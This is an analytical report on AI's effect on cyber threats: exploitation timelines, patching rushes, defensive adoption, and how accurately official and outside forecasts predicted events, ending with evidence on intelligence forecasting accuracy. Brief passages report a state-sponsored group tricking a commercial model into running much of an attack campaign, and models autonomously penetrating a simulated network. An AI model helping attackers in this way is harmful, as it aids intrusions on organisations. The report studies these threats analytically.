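Two researchers can get very different results from the same events. Suppose attackers first use one flaw 20 days before disclosure, another 2 days after it and a third 60 days after it. The mean time from disclosure to first use is 14 days and the median is 2 days. Leaving out the first flaw raises the mean to 31 days.

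The dates are uncertain too. One company may start counting when the software maker releases a fix, and another when the flaw is added to a public database. The first known attack may not have been the first, and each security company sees mainly its own customers. No attack has been observed on most vulnerabilities, so the averages describe a minority of flaws.

Attacks in recent periods also tend to look faster than they were. A dataset compiled in December 2026 can include an October flaw that attackers used after three days, but not one that they will first use in March. October's average time to attack will rise as slower cases are added. Someone who compares it with the 2024 average before then could mistake the difference for a sign that AI has sped up attacks.

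Published examples show that defenders sometimes have no time to respond before an attack, but they don't show that AI is the reason. *Security after signatures* (2026), by the security company Darktrace, lists three flaws from 2025 that the company saw attackers exploit 7, 18 and 20 days before public disclosure. Darktrace sells software that looks for unusual behaviour and chose cases that favour its approach, so they don't show what is average. According to iTnews, attackers also boasted on underground forums in 2025 that they had used HexStrike, an AI-based program, to exploit flaws in Citrix products within hours of their disclosure.

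Attackers can use a fix to find the flaw it repairs by comparing the old and new versions of the program. The consultancy Ankura described a 2026 attack on Microsoft's SharePoint software as an example of how quickly they can do this. Epoch AI's Firefox test showed that an open-weight model can do similar work cheaply, so it is reasonable to expect the time between a fix and an attack to shrink. But separating AI's effect from other causes would require comparable figures from before and after such models became available.

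Time to exploitation also misses much of what changed in late 2026. Most of the attacks that worried the NCSC in November relied on mistakes such as default passwords, which have no disclosure date. For these, a more useful measure is how long attackers need once they have picked a target. The FBI and Microsoft both reported that some ARTEX attackers gained privileged access in under three hours. These are the fastest known cases rather than typical ones, but a company with no security staff on duty overnight has to plan for them.

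### Emergency updates in October and November

In the last week of October 2026, governments and companies rushed to fix two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites. Researchers had found them with the help of AI. In theory, an attacker could use the flaws to take control of a web server without a password. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC had sent UK organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts about the flaws by 3 November.

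The number of alerts doesn't measure break-ins, and one organisation may have received several. But the episode shows how AI can affect people who don't use it. An organisation that had never used AI had to find staff to update its website that week because of flaws a model had helped to discover. This happened within days, and the work would have been much the same if no attacker had ever used the flaws.

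Hurried updates are also risky, because a faulty one can stop a working system. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, while a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press examined these outages in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyber attack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

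AI did have an indirect part in at least one of them. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the race to patch flaws that AI had found. The agency's David Imbordino had signed the June statement, which told organisations to install updates faster. The advice was sound, but following it leaves less time to test each update.

### How quickly defenders and governments have adopted new tools

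Many organisations still install updates too slowly to stop even the older threats. The NCSC found that even state-linked intruders often got in through flaws that already had a fix. Some equipment can't take updates at all. The British government's action plan of January 2026 classed about 28% of its technology as legacy, according to techUK. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can set deadlines for other federal agencies, but these don't apply to private companies. It gave the agencies until 17 July 2026 to fix one SharePoint flaw that attackers were already using, Ankura (2026) reported.

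Organisations have taken up some simple measures faster. In the year covered by the Review, the number of certificates under Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme for basic protections, rose by almost 20%. Enrolment in the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which tells organisations about signs of an attack on their systems, rose by 52%. But in the spring survey only one in ten businesses had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, according to techUK's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). The previous year's high-profile attacks had made people more aware of the danger but had not changed their behaviour much.

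In the same survey, almost half of businesses said that AI was not currently relevant to them, and those considering it worried about trust, cost and whether it would pay off. Medium-sized and large firms were more likely to be adopting AI tools. This roughly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI spreads slowly, although the survey is older than the June statement and includes many very small firms.

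Most of the public evidence on AI in intelligence and police work consists of plans. The FBI promised in a September 2026 strategy to "rapidly adopt agentic AI" and to use AI to sort large datasets and identify attackers, according to CyberScoop. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said her agency would "hardwire" AI agents into its cyber defence, The Record reported. Neither statement shows how much of this work AI already does, and agencies that keep their methods secret may have adopted more AI than they admit.

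Armed forces seem to adopt AI more readily for planning than for weapons, though Ukraine's use of it in drones suggests that war can shorten the delay for weapons.

Governments were also slower than companies to warn about ARTEX. CrowdStrike described the attacks on South Korean firms on 7 October. The FBI issued its notice on 13 November, and the NCSC published guidance on 24 November, about three months after the first known attacks. The official advice could still help, because most organisations had not yet been attacked, but a security team that waited for it would have acted only after the busiest weeks of October.

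Britain's most ambitious defensive project, Cyber Shield, will take much longer. It is a five-year programme in which AI agents would defend important networks in real time and look for weaknesses in them. The government announced £60 million for its first phase on 24 October. In November the government had not yet consulted on the technical standards, and the NCSC warned that AI-based defence would take time to mature. A smaller project, DROMOS, has already found hundreds of potential vulnerabilities in a pilot that used frontier AI to search government code, though people still have to check and fix them.

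The comparison with ARTEX is a little unfair to the government, because building a national defence system is much harder than downloading a program. But ARTEX was originally a defensive tool. A company's security team could have run it on its own systems when it came out in July and fixed the default passwords and configuration mistakes that attackers were looking for by August.

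## How official forecasts about AI have fared

The AI-assisted attacks of late 2026 provide a check on some of the forecasts British analysts made in 2024 and 2025. The NCSC published formal assessments of AI's effect on cyber threats in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. One unit, NCSC Assessment, wrote all three, and each looked about two years ahead. The first forecast period is over, the second has about a year left, and the third has barely begun.

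### The forecast of January 2024

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast that AI would "almost certainly" lead to more cyber attacks, and more damaging ones, by early 2026. On the probability yardstick, "almost certainly" means at least 95%, so it would have been a serious error if the forecast had proved wrong.

Official measures of cyberattack volume moved in opposite directions. Nationally significant incidents more than doubled in the year to August 2025, and "highly significant" ones rose by half to 18, according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). But in the government's survey, the share of businesses that had suffered a breach or attack fell from 50% to 43% over roughly the same period. The survey gives more support to the forecast about impact, because a larger share of businesses lost revenue or share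 value.

Neither source separates AI from everything else. Officials put the 2025 surge down to ransomware and the country's growing dependence on digital systems, TechRepublic reported. But the forecast was about AI's contribution, which is

attacks that happened − attacks that would have happened without AI

and nobody can observe the second number. AI's contribution could be positive even while the total falls. Read literally, a handful of extra attacks would be enough to make the forecast true, and the Chinese campaign that used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025 probably supplied them. So the judgement was very likely right, but since the analysts gave no amount, a company could not have used it to decide how much more to spend.

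The analysts wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had managed to use AI well. This is a poor test, because a new ransomware gang that used no AI would also push the numbers up. The test can also miss attackers' use of AI. The NCSC's count of nationally significant incidents fell sharply in the year to August 2026, perhaps because its definition changed, although in that same year Anthropic exposed a campaign that AI had mostly run.

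By the end of 2024, the agency was already stating its January forecast as fact. In the foreword to its Annual Review, NCSC (2024) wrote that criminals were using AI "to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks". This statement comes from the same agency and nearly repeats the forecast's wording, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Advanced uses and who would benefit

A second judgement from 2024 is easier to score. The analysts thought more advanced uses of AI in cyber attacks "unlikely to be realised before 2025", meaning a 25% to 35% probability. No such use before 2025 has come to light. The first large case became public in November 2025, about eleven months after the forecast period ended.

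The forecast held, but this is weak evidence of skill, because an analyst who had put the chance at 5% or at 45% would have been just as right. The judgement was also soon out of date. A company that read "unlikely" in January 2024 and stopped thinking about the subject would have been unprepared less than two years later.

The analysts were less successful in predicting what would hold attackers back. They expected good training data to remain crucial up to 2025, and thought sophisticated uses were "highly likely" to be restricted to groups with such data, expertise and money. They were right about who would be first, since the group behind the 2025 campaign was state-sponsored. But that group did not need to train a model on a collection of malware, because it could trick a commercial one into helping. Although the analysts had seen a "realistic possibility" that data and expertise would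 matter less as better models spread, they underestimated how soon anyone could get most of the skill by paying to use a commercial model.

They also rated how much AI would help different attackers with each part of an attack. The four ratings, from lowest to highest, were minimal, moderate, plain "uplift" and significant.

| Part of an attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, organised criminals, firms selling to states | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists |
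|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

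The levels have no units, and only one of the fifteen entries comes with a probability, so most of them can't be judged right or wrong. The analysts wrote that any limited help with malware, exploits and movement through networks was highly likely to go only to attackers who were already capable, but in the table novices get more help with malware and exploits than organised criminals do. The phrase "from a low base" partly explains this mismatch, but a reader could still find support for either outcome.

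The analysts expected AI to help least with moving through a network, rating its help there "minimal". In May 2026, less than four months after the forecast period ended, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was getting all the way through a simulated company network in most of its attempts. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because the simulation had no defenders and the result came after the forecast period. But it does suggest that "minimal" was the rating most likely to mislead someone planning beyond January 2026.

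All of this depended on the analysts' assumption of "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI". They wrote that a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no fix yet). Their example of transformative AI was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that learns to outperform people at most intellectual tasks.

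No such system appeared in the two years, so the assumption held under the analysts' definition. But reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and AISI's later estimates show faster progress in hacking from about then. Mythos, which was not AGI, followed in April 2026 and found thousands of possible flaws. The analysts had identified the right consequence but tied it to a single breakthrough, when ordinary improvements from one model to the next were enough to bring much of it about.

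### The forecast of May 2025

In 2024 the same NCSC unit expected vulnerability research to keep relying on human expertise in the near term. Sixteen months later, in May 2025, it said AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws was "highly likely" to be the most significant development in AI and cyber security up to 2027. This now looks like its best forecast. About a year later, Mythos was finding thousands of candidate vulnerabilities. The forecast included flaws in configuration as well as code, so it also covers the badly configured systems that ARTEX users attacked in the autumn of 2026.

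The forecasters were also partly right about automation. They thought it highly likely that by 2027 skilled attackers would be using AI to work at larger scale and avoid detection. The prediction about scale came true in October 2026, when one group attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days. There is much less evidence that AI helps attackers avoid detection, since the FBI found that ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic.

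The analysts called the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely up to 2027, and this is the judgement that matters most for the "months" claim. They did not define "advanced" or "fully automated", and it is unclear whether "to 2027" includes that year.

The judgement still holds for real attacks, since people made the main decisions in the ARTEX campaigns. But it looks out of date in the laboratory now that two models have solved Zero Energy by themselves.

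Which of these counts depends on what "development" means. If it means that somebody builds a system able to carry out such an attack, the models of late 2026 come close to making the judgement wrong. It still holds mainly because no security team was defending the simulated network. If "development" means that attackers actually carry out such an attack, the judgement could remain correct until the end of 2027.

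To count against the forecast on either reading, a documented case would have to involve an AI agent that was given only a goal by a person, then found a way into a defended organisation, moved through its network and reached the goal with no further human decisions. Investigators would need the attacker's logs, or equally good evidence, because an intrusion that looks automatic from the victim's side may have had someone steering it. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal would probably not qualify because, although nobody ordered it, no public evidence shows that it was an advanced attack from beginning to end.

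One such case would not prove the forecast wrong, because "unlikely" leaves a 25% to 35% chance that the thing happens. But the analysts attached no likelihood word to their next sentence, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop," so a single attack without a skilled person in control would make it false. A defender might have relied on this second statement when estimating how fast an attack could unfold.

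Near the start of the assessment the analysts also wrote, "Technical surprise is likely," which means a 55% to 75% chance on the yardstick. Something of the kind clearly happened, since AISI's staff saw two models beat both of their trend lines in April 2026. But the analysts didn't define a surprise, and in a field that moves this fast something will always surprise someone. The sentence is more useful as a warning about the other judgements. If analysts think they will probably be surprised, a forecast such as "unlikely to 2027" may need replacing well before 2027.

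The analysts were most confident in the judgements that were least likely to prove wrong. Five of the six key judgements contain the words "almost certainly", and all five describe a direction, a gap or a need without giving an amount. For example, the analysts were almost certain that there would be a divide between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that were more vulnerable. Old and new systems were already divided in this way in 2025. The analysts used "unlikely" and "realistic possibility" for their riskier predictions, about automation and about whether critical systems would become more vulnerable.

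Public accounts of the assessment changed how confident it sounded. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it at an NCSC conference, called it a declassified intelligence assessment and said that AI "is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks, Tech Monitor reported. He left out the analysts' small remaining doubt. Tech Monitor itself understated their confidence, writing that AI tools would "likely" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027, where the analysts had written "almost certainly". Someone scoring the forecast from the article would think the analysts had allowed at least a 25% chance of being wrong, when they had allowed at most 5%.

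### "By 2028" and "months" in the same week

In his RUSI lecture on 17 June 2026, Horne cited an NCSC assessment that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology in Britain's critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Five days later he signed the joint statement that gave a timeline of months.

The two forecasts don't obviously conflict. A forecast with a deadline covers everything before the deadline, so an attack in July 2026 would have satisfied it. They also describe different stages, since the lecture was about what attackers would do to particular systems and the joint statement was about how capable models, attackers and defenders would become. An attacker can have an ability for a long time before using it. Horne stressed that hostile states were already gaining footholds in infrastructure for use in a future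 conflict. They may never use those footholds if no conflict comes.

The dates are also closer together than they sound. The "by 2028" deadline was about 18 months after the lecture if it means before that year starts, or about 30 months if it includes the whole year. Graeme Stewart of the security company Check Point said 2028 was "not a distant horizon but the next product cycle". An operator that replaces its control systems every ten or fifteen years needs to make a decision now in either case.

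Horne's two forecasts conflict if the joint statement was about effects. "Highly likely" means 80% to 90%, which leaves a 10% to 20% chance that by 2028 attackers will not have used AI even against known flaws in old equipment. Anyone who expected AI to transform real attacks on Britain within months should have been almost certain that attackers would do at least that by 2028. The forecasts therefore fit together best if the "months" sentence was about ability, and attackers' use of AI against infrastructure follows at a pace that depends on what they want.

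The lecture also shows how hard it can be to establish what an official forecast was. In RUSI's published summary, attackers "will likely" exploit the known flaws "at scale". "Likely" is a lower probability than the "highly likely" in Infosecurity Magazine's version, and "at scale" is a harder condition to meet. One use of AI against one old water pump could fulfil the magazine's version, but not RUSI's.

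In May 2025 the analysts had already judged that AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws by 2027, and that this was highly likely to increase the threat to critical infrastructure. In 2026 they named a more concrete event and allowed a later date. So the dates in their formal judgements had not moved closer, though one might expect that from an agency about to announce a timeline of months.

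### The forecast of November 2026

The newest assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out with the Annual Review on 3 November and covers the period to 2028. In the Review, the NCSC judged it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. The Next Web reported that the agency also thought it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would "routinely" use AI in cyber operations for geopolitical goals by then. In a summary line for *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC called AI "unlikely" to change what hostile actors want, but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

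The ransomware forecast is the easiest to check because customers and regulators usually find out when criminals lock up the computers of a power or water company. But checking it still requires a definition of AI-powered malware. If the term covers any malicious program written with an AI assistant, the forecast could come true very soon and may already have. The forecast is a much stronger claim if the term means a program that uses an AI model to make decisions while it spreads.

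Only states and the agencies watching them can know whether those states use AI "routinely". The trade body techUK weakened this forecast in its summary, writing that states "will be able to use AI" by 2028, which they could already do in 2025. The NCSC's press office made the infrastructure forecast stronger by omitting any word for likelihood from its headline, "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years" (NCSC, *Cyber chief*).

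On the same day, Horne warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents "in the coming months", which The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* printed next to the forecast for 2028. This repeated the pattern from June. The analysts gave a probability for specific attacks over two years, while their chief executive spoke of months and gave no probability. Chief executives have a sensible reason to do this, since they have to persuade boards to spend money this year. But it means that nobody can score most of the urgent statements for accuracy.

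Four weeks later, the NCSC's Peter Haigh responded to the Zero Energy results in a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. He wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The November assessment may still prove right, since it concerns what attackers do by 2028 and Haigh was writing about what models can do. But he was telling organisations that had based their plans on the assessment to reconsider them after a month. This fits the milder of the two claims in the June statement, that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months.

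### Officials outside the cyber agencies

Other officials have put dates on AI in speeches and interviews, where no standard requires a likelihood word.

In June 2023 Matt Clifford, an AI adviser to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told TalkTV that the models he expected in two years' time could create threats, through biological weapons or cyber attacks, that might kill many people. Some newspapers reported this as a warning that humanity had two years left, and Clifford objected that the headlines did not reflect his views. By June 2025 no AI-assisted attack was known to have caused mass deaths. That would make the newspapers' version wrong, but it does not refute Clifford. He said only that the models could create such threats, a claim that hardly any outcome would have refuted.

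At the EU's annual budget conference on 20 May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. She said the Commission now expected this to happen in 2026.

She did not explain what approaching human reasoning would involve, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. The models that solved Zero Energy formed hypotheses and designed experiments to test them, which is reasoning in any ordinary sense. Yet none of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own staff's work met the standard it expects of employees. Because "approach" is a loose word, her forecast probably counts as correct. If her account of the earlier view is accurate, European officials brought their expected date forward by about 24 years within one seven-year budget, so their original estimate was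 far too late.

Ben Buchanan, who had been the Biden White House's adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable systems within a couple of years. He thought they would fit the label AGI, a term he disliked, and would quite likely arrive during Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029. But he doubted that AI would by then manage every intellectual task a person can do. The forecast is still open, and its wording will leave room to argue over whether he was right. Buchanan had already left office when he made it, so it was an informed personal opinion, not a government assessment.

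The official forecast with the clearest result is AISI's prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. It was wrong, and the error is clear because AISI named a specific test and group of models. A vaguer forecast of "rapid progress in 2026" would have looked better but been less useful.

### How forecasters outside government did

Like officials, other forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 participants. They included experts in subjects such as AI and biology, as well as "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

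The institute reviewed the short-term questions in 2025, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four were about AI's performance on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. The institute looked up the probability each group had given to the results that occurred.

| What happened by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
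| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had typically expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached it in July 2025. The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions but still gave each result less than a 50% chance. Both groups expected some climate technologies to advance faster than they did, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general.

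The table covers only four questions, and they are related. A forecaster who underestimated language models in 2022 would have got all four wrong for the same reason, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The questions also concern only test results, so they are not evidence that the same people would underestimate how fast hospitals adopt AI or how many companies attackers break into.

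More recent forecasts have missed in both directions. Cotra's forecast for METR's time horizons soon looked too low, while the AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier. Even a group that works on the question full time and publishes its model can change its answer by years within twelve months, so government analysts who publish every year or two are unlikely to predict the month of a change more accurately.

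### Too slow, too fast or too vague

When officials have been wrong about what AI can do, they have mostly underestimated how fast it would improve. AISI was too cautious about Zero Energy, the NCSC expected in 2024 that finding flaws would still depend on human experts, and officials told Axios that Chinese and Japanese developers had caught up sooner than intelligence agencies expected. Outside forecasters also underestimated the pace. So if the "months" sentence is about what AI can do, the record gives no reason to dismiss it as typical official exaggeration.

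Forecasts of AI's use and effects show no similar pattern. The NCSC's analysts expected existing methods of attack to get faster and more common, with people still in charge, and investigators mostly found this in 2026. Nobody has identified a case in which AI did serious damage that the analysts had called unlikely. If the agencies meant that attacks themselves would change fundamentally within months, they went well beyond their own formal forecasts, which have held up so far.

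Vagueness is a more common problem in these official forecasts than either kind of error. Only two have proved clearly right or wrong. The NCSC's forecast on advanced uses before 2025 was right, and AISI's on Zero Energy was wrong. The rest are still open, came true but were worded so that they could hardly have failed, or depend on what a word such as "advanced" or "approach" means.

Two results can't show how reliable a forecaster is, and even a longer run of successes would be weaker evidence than it looks. An agency whose "almost certain" forecasts came true only 80% of the time would still get five in a row right about once in three tries (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The NCSC's forecasts also share the same authors and many assumptions, so a single wrong idea about AI could make several of them wrong at once.

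## How well intelligence agencies forecast in general

The official record on AI is short, but researchers have checked several thousand intelligence forecasts on other subjects. *How good is your batting average?* (Marchio, 2016), a history of early American attempts to score such forecasts, opens with the remark that no question to an analyst could be more legitimate, or harder to answer, than the one in its title. According to Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, many people in intelligence resist scientific measurement and prefer to have an analysis reviewed critically.

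### A good record in Canada

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) provides the most detailed evidence. It covers reports that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. In the internal versions, the analysts expressed the probability of each forecast as both a phrase and a number out of ten. For example, they thought it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two experts from outside the division then worked out what had happened.

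Of the 1,514 forecasts in the final set, 94% gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. The mean Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better), was 0.074. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. Forecasts for less than six months ahead distinguished events that happened from those that didn't about as well as longer-range forecasts did.

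The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct most of it by making each probability more extreme, with the formula

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

where f is the original probability, t is the corrected one and a sets the strength of the correction. The best value for a was 2.2, which turns a forecast of 75% into one of about 92%. The correction cut the typical distance from perfect calibration from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. It fits this one group of analysts, and Mandel and Barnes warned other agencies not to copy it without studying their own forecasts first.

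The analysts were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest this is because analysts must defend their work to sceptical managers and officials. If so, a formal assessment on an important subject may understate what its writers know. This is a reason to take the NCSC's "highly likely" seriously, though nobody has published a similar study of the NCSC.

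The final set excluded about a third of the division's straightforward forecasts. In some, the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", which they thought too vague to convert into a number. In others, the experts couldn't confidently agree whether the event had happened, usually because the forecast was imprecise. Giving these forecasts middling values made the overall score only slightly worse. But the "months" sentence in the June statement would probably have been excluded too, so the good Canadian results are weak evidence about the accuracy of sentences of that kind.

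### Were the questions easy?

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who study forecasting, doubted that the Canadian results showed unusual skill. In *Judging political judgment* (2014), they pointed out that the analysts had been almost perfectly right on more than half of the questions, so those questions may have been easy. Forecasting the weather is much easier in Phoenix, where it hardly varies, than in St Louis. Similarly, most pairs of hostile countries don't go to war in any given six months, so an analyst who always expects peace will usually be right.

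Tetlock's earlier study found that political experts were poor forecasters. The best experts' forecasts accounted for about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts. But his experts often forecast five years or more ahead, whereas 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. His experts were also anonymous, so they had less to lose by being wrong.

Mandel and Barnes had asked experts to sort the questions into easier and harder ones, and the analysts did well on both. Tetlock and Mellers replied that the experts sorted them afterwards, when a question can look easier than it was. They also asked what the "harder" questions were being compared with.

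Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, used a larger set of 3,622 forecasts to test the objection that easy questions explained the good results. If so, the analysts should have done worse on their reports' key judgements, which deal with the main issues, but they did equally well. Forecasts close to 0% or 100%, presumably the easiest, also separated events from non-events less well than the less certain ones.

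This makes it unlikely that a few trivial questions produced the whole result. It doesn't show how well the same analysts would forecast a less predictable subject, because all the questions came from the same kind of report. Mandel and Barnes also could not score 1,609 of the forecasts, or 44%, because the wording was too imprecise.

Readers lose information when analysts word a forecast vaguely, even if they have a clear probability in mind. In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed about a decade of the Canadian research and found that much of the forecasts' accuracy disappears if readers decide for themselves what words such as "likely" mean. A fixed scale like the British probability yardstick solves this problem only for readers who know it. Mandel and Irwin recommend that agencies print numerical probabilities.

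### American reports that predicted too much change

American reports did much worse in a smaller study. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 reports that US intelligence agencies had published between October 2012 and May 2014 and regarded as some of their best work. Stastny and Lehner compared these forecasts with a *prediction market*, in which people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays one dollar costs 60 cents, the price implies a chance of about 60%. This market ran on a classified network, and its users traded in points.

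The reports expressed likelihoods in words rather than numbers, so Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts to read them and estimate the probability each one implied. On average, the estimates from the reports were 42 percentage points away from what happened, and the market's were 30 points away. Both sets of estimates greatly overstated how many events would happen.

| Forecast probability | Share that happened: reports | Share that happened: market |
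|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 21% of 19 | 3% of 33 |
| About 30% | 3% of 29 | 11% of 35 |
| About 50% | 9% of 22 | 30% of 10 |
| About 70% | 33% of 24 | 27% of 15 |
| About 90% | 60% of 5 | 100% of 6 |

The table implies that only 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who gave every event a zero chance would have been off by 18 points on average, closer than either the reports or the market, but would have missed all 18 events. A good average score therefore doesn't necessarily make a forecaster useful. Still, when these reports implied that something would probably happen, it usually didn't.

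The comparison with the market is less secure. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, the readers' estimates of what a report meant differed by 50 percentage points or more. Mandel objected that the readers' estimates followed their own opinions, so the study had partly measured how good the five readers were at forecasting. Lehner and Stastny replied that personal and report forecasts of the same events will naturally resemble each other, and that they were testing the reports as readers understood them. The meaning readers take from a warning is what matters to a board deciding how to respond. But with only five readers, the exact size of the market's advantage is uncertain.

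### Amateurs and analysts with secrets

Between 2010 and 2015, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, funded a forecasting tournament to look for better methods. It chose five teams from universities and industry, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?* The Good Judgment Project, led by Mellers and Tetlock, won. It recruited more than 2,000 volunteers, trained some of them to avoid common errors, put people into teams, and combined their forecasts with a formula that gave the best forecasters more weight. The project identified its "superforecasters" through this process.

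The evidence that gifted amateurs forecast better than intelligence analysts is weaker than people often suggest, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company that grew out of the project, have acknowledged. People often cite a November 2013 report by the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst who could read intercepted messages and other secrets. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler write that the project's best methods were 34.7% more accurate than the classified prediction market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. But those methods combined forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary volunteers, and nobody has compared the superforecasters alone with the analysts. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so the source of his figure is unclear.

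The research consultancy Arb examined the same comparison in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). The volunteers did about as well in their own prediction market as the analysts did in theirs, and a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse. Much of the project's advantage therefore came from its formula, which weighted people by their record and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. The project's researchers had also picked this formula after trying many, though several others did nearly as well.

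Secret information didn't give the analysts a visible advantage on these questions, which is useful to know when officials imply that they have seen more than they can publish. But the public had to be able to see the questions, so they can't have included subjects whose existence is secret. Analysts in the classified market may also have been forecasting outside their specialities. Someone who has tested an unreleased AI model knows something about it that a clever volunteer can't work out from newspapers.

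The agencies made little use of either method. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the classified market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but that by one estimate only 10 to 20 finished reports cited it. Its funding ended in 2020. In 25 interviews, national security professionals most often attributed the limited use of these methods to bureaucratic politics, officials' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of how accurate the methods were.

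### What officials believe before they do the analysis

The Canadian reports were underconfident, but individual officials are usually overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes surveys of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO member and partner countries. The officials judged how likely statements were to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they were 90% sure that a statement was true, it was true only 57% of the time. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project were much less overconfident. When they gave an event a 95% chance, it happened about 85% of the time.

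The officials were especially prone to believing false statements. Statements they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 percentage points, but the error was 33 points for statements they rated as highly likely. The pattern was the same for questions about the future and the present, and two minutes of training reduced the problem.

The officials answered the survey quickly, without any of the checking that goes into an intelligence report. Managers and often other experts had reviewed the Canadian forecasts, which may be why the results were so different. An official's answer in an interview is probably more like a survey answer than a report. The June statement is harder to classify, because six agencies approved it but nobody has said whether analysts tested its forecast in the usual way.

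### Technology and the problem of dates

Most questions in these studies were about politics. They covered periods of months and usually had a clear yes or no answer, and the safest answer was often that nothing would change. Forecasting technology is different because people who work on a weapon or a computer program are trying to change it, and the hard part is predicting when they will succeed.

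The first Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known example of an intelligence agency predicting too late a date. In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that it was "remotely possible" that the Soviet Union would have a bomb by mid-1950, but that mid-1953 was the most probable date. It repeated these dates on 1 July 1949. The Soviet Union tested its bomb eight weeks later, on 29 August. On 20 September, after an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the explosion, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date in another memorandum.

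The analysts were sure that Stalin wanted the bomb, but they misjudged how fast his scientists could build it. This was partly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium and partly because they didn't know how much Soviet spies had learned from the American project. They had given a range of dates, which is good practice, but the test came almost a year before the earliest one.

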